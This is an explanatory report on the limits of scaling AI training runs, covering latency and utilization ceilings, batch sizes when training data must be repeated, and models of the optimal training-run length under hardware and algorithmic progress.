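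Batch size is the largest source of doubt. For a run as large as Llama 3.1 405B's, the rule in Epoch AI's simulation gives batches of about 9 million tokens, while Meta used 16 million. That difference alone would raise the limits about threefold. When Epoch AI used the batch-size law from Zhang and colleagues instead, the utilization limit rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI converted the law to tokens correctly, but a run at the higher limit would use batches of about 340 million tokens and train on over 3 quadrillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many as the longest runs used to fit the law.

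DeepSeek's law moves the utilization limit to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider rather optimistic. DeepSeek trained many of its models on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, so the law may not hold for models that follow the rule. Under similar assumptions, the latency wall rises to as much as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year.

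The limits could also be lower. The simulation uses batches of about 27 million tokens at the utilization limit. Merrill and colleagues saw the useful batch size level off at 17 million tokens, and capping batches there would roughly halve that limit. Both limits are also inversely proportional to the number of training tokens per parameter. At Llama 3.1 405B's 39 tokens per parameter, they would be about half as high as in the table of run lengths.

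A developer could instead build wider models with fewer layers, which have shorter steps and larger matrices to divide among chips. It is unclear how much this would reduce performance. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether their choice of depth was the best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little other research on the question.

Better hardware would help as well. The simulation gave these utilization limits for three-month runs of dense models:

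| Hardware | Utilization limit |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Any number of H100s joined at NVLink speed | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NVLink speed throughout and a tenth of the delays | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |

NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, joins only eight of them in a standard H100 server. The last row exceeds the original latency wall because cutting delays to a tenth raises the wall a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think a tenth is close to the best that anything like today's technology could achieve.

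NVIDIA's newer systems join 72 GPUs with NVLink, which puts the hardware somewhere between the first and third rows of the table. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's results stop at the H100, and *Throughput Optimization as a Strategic Lever in Large-Scale AI Systems* (2026) still repeats their limits of 2 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Their simplified formula, which treats each group of linked GPUs as one large chip, suggests that groups of 72 would raise the utilization limit 81-fold. That estimate is too high, because the simulation showed only a 20-fold gain even with every H100 on NVLink.

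For chips like the H100, the gain from groups of 72 is therefore probably no more than 20-fold. Faster chips offset some of this gain, because in the simplified formula, doubling a chip's arithmetic speed without improving its memory or network cuts the utilization limit sixteenfold. Larger groups add only bandwidth, so they don't change the latency wall.

The simulation also assumes that chips never fail. Meta's cluster of 16,384 GPUs had an interruption about every 2.8 hours. At the same rate per chip, 2.5 million H100s would have one about every 67 seconds, and the 10 million at the twelve-month limit one every 17 seconds. A run that had to restart each time would make no progress, so software would have to replace failed chips while the others continued. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think developers can probably manage this, and Epoch AI considers failures an engineering problem that sets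 no fundamental limit.

### Where the largest runs of 2026 stand

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is among the largest training runs with a public estimate of their computation. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) gives almost 10²⁷ operations, a figure the New York Times took from Epoch AI's estimates. That is about twice the computation of Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI had previously listed. *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

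The LessWrong figure is a rough guess, and the company it describes has not published its own. Another LessWrong page, *my picture of the present in ai*, shows how to reach the figure. It starts from 300 megawatts of power for chips, enough for about 200,000 H100s, which together have a peak speed of 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in an 8-bit number format. Running them for three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

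The largest known runs therefore use 15 to 20 times less computation than the utilization limit for a three-month run on H100s, and more than 10,000 times less than the latency wall. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they will reach the utilization limit around the middle of 2028 and the latency wall about four years later. The LessWrong page that discusses Mythos 5 includes a forecast of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which would be at the utilization limit. Larger groups of chips could delay reaching that limit by up to two years.

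The square law also gives the shortest time for a run of today's size at good utilization. For 10²⁷ FLOP, it is about 20 days, using roughly 550,000 H100s at close to full speed. The latency wall sets a lower minimum of about 15 hours. Both times would be longer if part of the computation went into reinforcement learning, in which a model has to generate text before learning from it. Runs of this size last for months, so a developer with more chips could still shorten them before data movement became the limit.

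Developers are adding those chips quickly. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes OpenAI president Greg Brockman describing GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The run used NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell chips in groups of 72. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that another 400,000 are on the way.

Electricity and money may limit runs before latency does. Epoch AI's study of how far training could grow by 2030 put the latency wall at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, but expected power supply, followed by chip production, to limit developers to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On H100s, a run of that size would cost over 200 billion dollars at September 2024 rental prices. It would also be ten times the three-month utilization limit, so using those chips efficiently would require training for about nine and a half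 months.

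## When data must be repeated, small batches make runs long

The limits described so far assume that a developer never runs out of new text. A run at the three-month utilization limit would train on about 260 trillion tokens, 17 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B did. But Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by only about 3% a year, far more slowly than training computation. A developer who runs out of new text can train on the same text again.

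Repeated text works best with small batches, which means training takes many steps, each with fewer tokens to divide among chips. Min (2026) measured how this changes the trade-off between chips and time in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*.

### The best batch size for repeated text

Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on pools of 0.33, 1 and 3 billion unique tokens. The main comparison of batch sizes used the 1-billion-token pool, split into sequences of 4,096 tokens. For each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes over the pool, then measured the loss on 100 million tokens held out from training. This validation loss reveals overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

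These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with step counts calculated from the passes and batch sizes:

| Sequences per batch | Passes | Training steps | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 305,000 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 20 | 153,000 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 20 | 76,000 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 16 | 31,000 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 12 | 11,000 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 8 | 3,800 | 3.124 |

The loss is lowest at a batch size of 64 sequences and rises on either side. The best run at that size takes 20 times as many steps as the best run with 512 sequences. The two smaller models also did best at 64. When Min repeated some of the 1.5-billion-parameter runs on three separate samples of text, the losses differed by at most 0.006.

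A batch of 64 sequences is about 262,000 tokens. For the same amount of computation, DeepSeek's law for single-pass training gives a batch size of 1.2 million tokens. Schaipp's formula gives a closer figure, about 450,000 for a run on 20 billion fresh tokens. Earlier work on repeated data had kept the batch size fixed. Kim and colleagues used 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 128 sequences of 2,048. Both come to about 262,000 tokens, so these teams were already close to the best size that Min found and had no reason to notice how much a larger batch would worsen results.

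Min thinks the noise in small-batch gradients limits overfitting. With batches of 512 sequences, the training loss eventually fell below that of the 64-sequence run, but the validation loss stayed higher, so what the model had learned carried over less well to new text. With batches of 16, the additional steps also lowered the training loss without helping on new text.

This evidence fits the explanation but does not show that the noise is the cause. Min tried a more direct test, adding artificial noise to large-batch updates, but training became unstable. After Min added other protections against overfitting, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128 sequences, which gives the explanation some indirect support.

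### GPUs and time as separate budgets

Min distinguishes four situations, according to whether GPUs, time, both or neither are limited. A developer with plenty of both can use the best batch size and number of passes. If only GPUs are scarce, each one can process several parts of the batch in turn before the weight update, which produces the same model but takes longer. If only time is scarce, the developer has to enlarge the batch, make fewer passes or spread each step over more GPUs. If both are scarce, the developer has to choose the batch size, the number of passes and the division of work together.

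Large batches do better under a short deadline, but small ones can do better given more time. In about 3,800 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.124 with 512 sequences per batch. With 64 sequences per batch, the same number of steps covered the data only once, and the loss was 3.397. But after about 15,000 steps, the loss with the smaller batch had fallen to 3.108, lower than the larger batch achieved at any training length. At eight sequences per GPU, the larger batch occupies 64 GPUs and the smaller one only 8, and each step takes about the same time. A developer with 64 GPUs and time for 15,000 steps would therefore get a better model by using only 8 of them than by using them all to enlarge the batch.

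The crossover depends on how well the training method prevents overfitting. Min's improved recipe cuts the documents into new sequences on every pass, uses the same weights to represent tokens at the model's input and output, and applies weight decay to those weights. With batches of 64 sequences, the best loss fell from 2.977 to 2.946, and the number of useful passes rose from 20 to 32. With batches of 512, the loss fell more, from 3.124 to 3.030, and the number of useful passes rose from 8 to 28.

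With this recipe, the 512-sequence batch reached its best loss after about 13,000 steps, and the 64-sequence batch overtook it between 15,000 and 31,000 steps. Better protection against overfitting therefore makes extra chips useful under longer deadlines, but it does not remove the crossover. In Min's own example, 64 GPUs with a large batch gave the best loss within 8,000 steps, but 16 GPUs with a smaller batch did better within 32,000 steps.

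### Why fresh text favours larger batches

In single-pass training under a deadline, a larger batch usually helps because the model sees more new text in the same number of steps. In Schaipp's formula, doubling the batch from 1 million to 2 million tokens lowers the loss by about 0.066 if the number of steps stays the same. Each further doubling lowers the loss by a smaller amount but never raises it.

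With a fixed pool of text, a larger batch means more passes through the text in the same time. Using batches of 256 sequences, the 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 12 passes in about 11,000 steps and reached a loss of 3.037. Batches of 512 would have allowed 24 passes in that time, but under the original recipe the model was already overfitting by the twelfth pass, when its loss had risen to 3.198.

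Run length also affects single-pass training and training on repeated text differently. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports single-pass runs that used the same type of learning-rate schedule as Min, which holds the rate steady for most of the run. Early in that steady phase, larger batches needed more text than smaller ones to reach the same loss, but later they needed less. For repeated text, however, Min found that longer runs favour smaller batches.

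Repetition also lengthens a run because a model learns less from a repeated token than from a fresh one. With batches of 64 sequences, Min's 20 passes over 1 billion tokens trained the model about as well as 8 billion fresh tokens. The model needed about 2.5 times as many steps as it would have with enough new text.

### The 22.6-year run

To see what this could mean for a large model, Min estimated the best run for 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. The estimate starts from curves of loss against number of passes, fitted to nine combinations of model size and pool size. For each curve, Min found the first pass at which the loss came within 0.001 of its minimum. Fits to these nine values and to twelve measurements of the best batch size gave

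passes = 37.64 × N^−0.699 × U^0.511

sequences per batch = 101.8 × N^−0.136 × U^0.357

where N is the number of parameters and U the number of unique tokens, both in billions.

For the 70-billion-parameter model, these formulas give 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, or 6.3 million tokens. The run would process 2.14 quadrillion tokens in 340 million steps. Min assumes that four H100s work on each sequence and that a step takes 2.1 seconds, so the run would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s.

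The total computation is about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the public estimate for GPT-6 Astra. A run of that size would normally take months on far more chips. If all 2.14 quadrillion tokens were fresh, the critical-batch-size law from Zhang and colleagues would allow batches of about 285 million tokens. The run would then take 7.5 million steps of 2.1 seconds each, or six months, on about 280,000 H100s. Both figures are extreme extrapolations, but they show how much a shortage of text could limit the number of chips a run can use.

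The two formulas together imply that training a model of the same size on ten times as much unique text requires about 14 times as many steps, compared with 3.4 times as many in single-pass training at the critical batch size.

Min presents the 22.6 years as an illustration, and the estimate is too uncertain to be more than that. It is for a model 47 times as large as the largest in the experiments, and a pool of text over 3,000 times as large. The formula for the number of passes fits its nine values almost perfectly, but the fitting procedure had already forced the curves behind those values to follow nearly the same pattern. The batch-size formula fits its twelve measurements much less closely.

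The underlying loss curves also appear to fail at this scale. For 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, their formula gives a loss above 160, while real models score around 2 or 3. Min uses the formula only to obtain the nine values, not to predict such a model's loss, so the estimate cannot show how much worse the model would be if a developer stopped after, say, 20 passes instead of 214.

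The 2.1-second step is also an assumption, and Min calls it optimistic for this arrangement of chips. It is still far longer than the minimum set by latency. For a model with 100 layers, the formula from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph gives a minimum step time of 3.6 milliseconds, and 340 million steps of that length would take two weeks. No practical cluster would come close to that speed, but a developer could make the steps considerably shorter than 2.1 seconds.

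### Ways to shorten the run

The most direct way is to divide the work on each sequence among more GPUs, which leaves the batch size and the loss unchanged. Min simulated step times for several arrangements of a 70-billion-parameter model. Applied to the 340 million steps, they give:

| GPUs per sequence | H100s | Time per step | Length of run | Chip time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,144 | 2.10 seconds | 22.6 years | 1 |
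| 8 | 12,288 | 1.08 seconds | 11.6 years | about 1.03 |
| 16 | 24,576 | 0.69 seconds | 7.4 years | 1.3 |
| 32 | 49,152 | 0.56 seconds | 6.0 years | 2.1 |
| 64 | 98,304 | 0.59 seconds | 6.4 years | 4.5 |

The first doubling uses almost no extra chip time, because much of each original step goes into combining gradients and sharing updated weights between copies of the model, and after the doubling each GPU has less of this data to send. Beyond 32 GPUs per sequence, the extra communication makes the steps longer. Even the fastest arrangement takes six years. These step times come from a simulation with batches of 1,024 sequences, and Min did not measure them on a real cluster.

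Making fewer passes saves both chips and time. With the improved recipe, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.946 after 32 passes, 2.967 after 16 and 3.020 after 8. Halving the run from 32 passes to 16 raised the loss by only 0.021. The target of coming within 0.001 of the minimum is very strict, and most developers would probably stop much earlier.

A larger batch saves more time but raises the loss more. For the same model and recipe, going from 64 to 512 sequences cut the steps needed to reach the best loss to about a ninth and raised that loss by 0.084. Min tried several ways to keep the benefits of small batches while using large ones. The most promising was DiLoCo, in which groups of GPUs train separately for a number of steps (here 32) before combining their changes. It did not consistently lower the validation loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion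 test, by 1.7 to 3.1 percentage points over the better of two ordinary runs with the same number of steps.

The developer could also train a larger model, which needs fewer passes. In Min's formulas, a model ten times as large needs a fifth of the passes and about 3.7 times fewer steps, although each step involves more work. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that beyond some point, a developer should use extra computation to train a larger model instead of repeating the data more.

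Another option is to train several models at the same time and average their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models do not have to communicate during training, so a developer can add chips without lengthening the run. On 200 million tokens of text, Kim and colleagues found that an ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than they estimated for a single model of unlimited size. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) found that ensembles trained on 100 million tokens kept improving with more computation, whereas an earlier single-model recipe got worse beyond about 10¹⁹ FLOP.

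Min leaves out ensembles because using one requires running every model in it. Kim and colleagues avoided this by training a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and the single model kept 83% of the improvement. But that requires another training run after the first. The models in a large ensemble also worked best with about twice as many passes over the data, so ensembling can lengthen the original run as well.

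## The longest run worth starting

Even a run far shorter than the 22.6 years in Min's illustration may not be worth starting, because a run that starts later has less time to train but can use better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the run length that best balances this trade-off.

### Waiting for better chips

Suppose a developer has a fixed sum to spend on chips and wants the best possible model by a deadline T. The developer buys all the chips on the day the run starts and uses them until the deadline. The computation per year that a dollar buys grows exponentially with the purchase date, at a rate g. (This rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so chips that improve 1.35-fold a year have a g of ln 1.35, or 0.30.)

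A run of length L has to start at T − L. The chips on sale then have a speed per dollar proportional to exp(g × (T − L)), and they work for L years:

computation ∝ L × exp(g × (T − L))

The deadline is the same for every possible run, so the developer only has to maximise

L × exp(−g × L)

The slope of this expression is (1 − g × L) × exp(−g × L). It is positive for short runs, negative for long ones and zero when

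L = 1/g

Delaying the start by a small fraction of a year, d, improves the chips by a proportion gd and shortens the run by a proportion d/L. Waiting therefore increases the run's total computation as long as g is greater than 1/L. The size of the budget and the speed of today's chips don't affect this result, because doubling either one doubles the computation of every possible run.

Sevilla and colleagues took g from an earlier estimate that the computation GPUs offer per dollar doubles every 2.46 years. That makes g 0.281 and the optimal run 3.6 years long. Suppose the deadline is five years away. A developer who starts at once gets five years of work from today's chips. Waiting 17 months leaves 3.6 years with chips 1.5 times as good, which equals 5.3 years on today's chips. Waiting three years leaves only two years with chips 2.3 times as good, which equals 4.6 years on today's chips.

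Astronomers had already made a similar calculation for their simulations. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Under that assumption, any calculation that would take more than about 26 months (18/ln 2) on current computers would finish sooner if the team waited and bought faster computers later.

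### Better algorithms and bigger budgets

Algorithms also improve, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes less computation each year. This yearly fall is called algorithmic progress, and researchers usually count better training data as part of it. A run's effective compute is its computation multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms.

If a developer has to choose the algorithms before the run starts, waiting brings better algorithms as well as better chips, so the two growth rates add. For algorithms, Sevilla and colleagues used a measurement from image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a growth rate of 0.541, or about 72% a year. The optimal length falls to 1/(0.281 + 0.541) = 1.22 years. The article's main conclusion, that large runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months, is based on this result.

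Budgets were growing faster still. The computation used in large runs had been doubling every 6.3 months, a continuous growth rate of about 1.31 a year. Subtracting the rate of hardware improvement leaves 1.03 for spending, which means budgets grew 2.8-fold a year. A developer who must spend the whole budget on the first day then has another reason to wait, because next year's budget will be larger.

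| What improves while the developer waits | Combined growth rate | Optimal length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.281 | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

Sevilla and colleagues corrected the last two results after publication. The article's introduction still mentions an optimum of less than three months, which does not match the corrected figures.

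The growth rate for budgets is probably too high, because some of the growth in computation came from longer runs. Sevilla and colleagues noticed this effect but judged it to be small. Epoch AI later put it at 1.53-fold a year. Subtracting that lowers the growth rate of spending to about 0.6 and lengthens the last optimum in the table from 6.5 months to 8.4.

### Chips that join during the run

If new chips can join a run already under way, a developer can buy them as money comes in instead of spending the whole budget on the first day.

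Let H be the speed that a dollar buys and I the total budget so far, growing at rates h and b. A run that starts at date S performs

computation = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du

with the integral running from S to T. The first term is the work of the chips bought at the start. In the second, the money that arrives at each later date u buys the chips on sale at that date, and they work for the remaining T − u years.

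A later start changes the first term by H(S) × I(S) × ((h + b) × L − 1). It also removes a slice from the beginning of the integral, worth H(S) × I(S) × b × L. Subtracting one from the other leaves

H(S) × I(S) × (h × L − 1)

The growth rate of the budget cancels out, so the optimal length is 1/h, or 3.6 years, the same as for a fixed budget. The developer gains nothing by waiting for next month's money, because it will buy next month's chips whether or not the run has started. Waiting does help with the money already in hand, which would buy better chips next month.

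This result changes when algorithms improve. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case, developed by Sebastian DeLorenzo, in which chips can join at any time but the algorithms stay as they were at the start. The whole computation is then multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms at date S, which grows at a rate s. Setting the slope to zero gives

h × L × (1 + s/(h + b)) + s × b/(h + b)² × (exp((h + b) × L) − 1) = 1

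The equation can't be solved for L using ordinary functions, but L is easy to find by trial. With h = 0.281, b = 1.03, s = 0.541 and L = 0.85 years, the first term is 0.337 and the second is 0.664. Their sum is 1.001, so the optimum is just under 0.85 years, or 10.2 months. The equation also reduces to the simpler cases, L = 1/(h + s) without budget growth and L = 1/h without algorithmic progress.

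The optimal run is shorter than the 14.6 months for hardware and algorithms alone because, with a growing budget, much of the computation happens near the end. Starting earlier adds only a little work from a small initial cluster, but all the chips that join later then have to run older algorithms.

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI repeated the calculation for hardware and algorithms in 2025 with newer growth rates. It put algorithmic progress at 3x a year, with an interval of 2x to 6x, and the improvement in hardware per dollar at 1.35x, with an interval of 1.25x to 1.47x. The optimal length is then

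1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.099 + 0.300) = 0.715 years

or 8.6 months. Allowing for the uncertainty in both rates gives an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

Nearly all of the change since 2022 comes from algorithms, whose growth rate doubled from 0.541 to 1.099, while the hardware rate hardly changed. Algorithms now account for nearly four-fifths of the combined rate.

The update leaves out rising budgets on the grounds that developers can, with some engineering effort, add chips during a run. But even when they can, budget growth still affects the optimal run length in the May 2026 equation unless algorithms stop improving. With the 2025 rates, that equation gives an optimum of 6.6 months if spending grows at 1.03, or 7.3 months at the corrected rate of 0.6. A developer whose budget is rising should therefore plan a run somewhat shorter than 8.6 months.

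### What a developer loses by missing the optimum

The optimum is flat. A run of length L gets the following share of the best attainable effective compute by the same deadline, where x is L divided by the optimal length:

share = x × exp(1 − x)

The table applies this to the 8.6-month optimum. Its figures are calculated from the model, not measured from real runs. The last column shows how much earlier a developer using the optimal length could have reached the same effective compute.

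| Run length | Share of the best attainable effective compute | Time behind an optimal run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% | 10.9 months |
| 3 months | 67% | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 94% | 15 days |
| 8.6 months | 100% | – |
| 12 months | 94% | 16 days |
| 18 months | 70% | 3.1 months |
| 24 months | 46% | 6.6 months |

Any length between about 5 and 13 months gets at least 90% of the best result. A developer therefore has little reason to extend a six-month run to nine months for effective compute alone, but extending a one-month run to three months more than doubles effective compute. These figures assume that computation is proportional to time, which stops being true near the limits on parallelism.

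The flat optimum also weakens one of the arguments for the model. One objection to the model is that developers often have no fixed deadline and can wait for a better result. Sevilla and colleagues reply that many developers start runs at different times, so on any given date, the AI system released with the most computation will come from the developer whose run was closest to the optimal length. Developers who train for much longer or shorter will fall behind, even if none of them has calculated the optimum. That is plausible for a two-year run, which would get less than half of the attainable effective compute. But a 6-month run and a 9-month run differ by only about 6% in effective compute, and differences in budget or skill would easily hide that gap.

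Some factors missing from the model favour shorter runs. Nobody knows how fast chips and algorithms will improve, and Sevilla and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is a reason not to commit money to one long project. Hardware failures and software errors can also force a developer to abandon a half-finished run. Another missing factor is that new chips arrive in generations rather than improving continuously, which could make the best run a few months longer or shorter.

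Renting changes the calculation more. The model assigns the full price of the chips to a single run, so a short run wastes most of what the developer paid for. A developer who rents pays only for the hours used, and the same money buys as much computation in one month as in ten. The developer should then wait until shortly before the deadline, when prices are lower and algorithms are better, and train briefly on a very large number of chips. Sevilla and colleagues limit this conclusion to runs that need only a small fraction of the rental market's capacity, which excludes the largest runs. A company that owns its chips and has other work for them falls between these two cases, because the chips keep some of their value after the run.

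### How fast algorithms improve

The rate at which algorithms improve affects the result most, and researchers' estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten. Researchers base most of these estimates on published models, either by comparing models of similar ability to see how much less computation the newer ones used, or by fitting a statistical model to the whole collection.

The figure of 3x a year matches the estimate from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which covered language models from 2012 to 2023. Ho now thinks progress is faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, though he calls the evidence shoddy. The estimates he collected range from about 1.1x to 300x a year, including their error margins. The 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms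 at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress matter less to a developer at the frontier. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of ability with less training computation than any model before them. A line through these models implies that the computation needed for a given level fell by 16x to 60x a year. But a developer can reach a known level with less computation through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the computation. The developer of the world's largest model has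 no larger model to copy, so waiting would not bring it that kind of saving.

Ho's 10x also includes improvements to post-training, the later stages that turn a model trained on plain text into an assistant or teach it to reason. A developer can use the latest post-training methods at the end of a run that began a year earlier. Only improvements that must be in place from the first day are a reason to delay the start, so 10x is probably too high for this calculation.

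Experiments that retrain old and new designs side by side give much lower rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy tests. Over the period, better data cut the computation needed 12-fold and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. The newest design and text together improved on the oldest by 1.57x a year. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach held the amount of data and the model size fixed and found a similar rate of about 1.6x a year.

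These experiments probably miss some of the progress. Patel and Han did not test improvements in synthetic data or in tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, and some changes to model design help only in large runs. But they suspect that careful selection of text matters more for the small models they trained than for large ones, which have the capacity to learn from poorer text too.

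*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, an essay from February 2026, argues for an even lower rate. It estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since the Transformer have raised training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes gains from better data, for which the essay gives no yearly rate. It also disputes the guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, partly on the grounds that it double-counts some gains. Suppose a developer adds chips, utilization drops from 60% to 40%, and engineers restore it to 60%. If the growth in computation already includes the added chips at 60% utilization, treating the repair as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms counts it twice. The formula for run length can have the same problem because it adds the rates for hardware and algorithms, which therefore must not overlap.

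One comparison in the essay avoids the problem because it measures total cost. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, nanochat, a small open project, matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The essay tentatively splits this roughly 600-fold fall in cost into 6x from hardware, 5x from learning algorithms, 2.5x from better use of the hardware and 8x from data. The split doesn't affect the combined growth rate, which is 0.91 a year and has an inverse of about 13 months. This is one small model, and a frontier run might not have become cheaper at the same rate.

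### Whether progress depends on scale

A second dispute is whether waiting brings better algorithms at all. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions of the past decade on small models by removing them one at a time. Most cut the compute needed for training by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes and the Transformer itself cut it by a factor of only 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

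But the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. In their runs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to 2023 budgets, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, or about 2.1x a year. The switch to Transformers and the switch to the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more computation in larger runs.

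Much of what looks like steady invention may therefore come from developers applying more computation to a few old ideas. The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary dense Transformers stays at a factor of two.

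A developer who keeps the same budget and starts a year later gets none of the algorithmic savings that come from scale, because those require a larger run. If all algorithmic progress were of this kind, better hardware would be the only reason to wait. With hardware improving 1.35x a year, the optimal run would then last 3.3 years.

The truth is probably less extreme. Ho points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying their results to the largest recent runs means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude or more. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about the same amount of training computation and did much better on MMLU. The difference corresponds to progress of 2x to 5x a year.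 Because computation was held roughly equal, this estimate is closer to what a developer could gain by waiting, although distillation may account for part of it.

### Signs of faster progress in 2026

All these rates describe the past, and progress may have sped up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D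 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

Effective compute grows through better algorithms and more training computation. If its growth rate doubles while training computation keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to make up the whole difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Algorithmic progress of 3x a year would then become 16x to 27x a year, and the optimal run would last 3.3 to 3.9 months.

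That is too short to use as a forecast, because some of the acceleration may come from post-training, which a developer doesn't have to wait for. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below half, arguing that Anthropic would also have increased the computation it uses for experiments. The cause matters to the length of a run only because it affects how long the faster pace will last. When the rate of progress changes over time, the developer has to compare 1/L with the rate when the run starts.

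### The optimum at different rates

The next table gives the recomputed optimum for the main estimates, assuming hardware improves 1.35x a year. The last column shows what would happen to a developer who planned an 8.6-month run and was wrong about algorithms. Both columns are again calculated from the model.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Basis | Optimal length | Share of the best result from an 8.6-month run |
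|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Core learning algorithms only | 21 months | 73% |
| 1.57x | Patel and Han, small models | 16 months | 85% |
| 2x | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 12 months | 95% |
| 3x | Epoch AI's central estimate | 8.6 months | 100% |
| 6x | High end of Epoch AI's interval | 5.7 months | 91% |
| 10x | Ho's best guess | 4.6 months | 79% |
| 60x | High end of Scher's range | 2.7 months | 37% |

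Between 2x and 6x a year, the optimal length falls from twelve months to less than six, but the 8.6-month run never loses more than 9%. A developer who accepts that range does not need to settle the dispute before choosing a length. Outside the range, the loss would be larger. At 60x a year, an 8.6-month run would be badly out of date by the time it finished, but that rate includes savings from distillation that a frontier developer cannot get by waiting. At 1.3x, the developer should train for well over a year, though only if better data adds no further gain or can be added after the run has started.

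## The best length once extra chips stop helping

Sevilla and colleagues assume that a developer who starts later can make up for lost time with better or more chips. This stops being true near the limits on parallelism. In Min's simulation of a 70-billion-parameter model, for example, steps stopped getting shorter beyond 32 GPUs per sequence. A developer in that position who starts two months late loses two months of training steps, whatever the budget.

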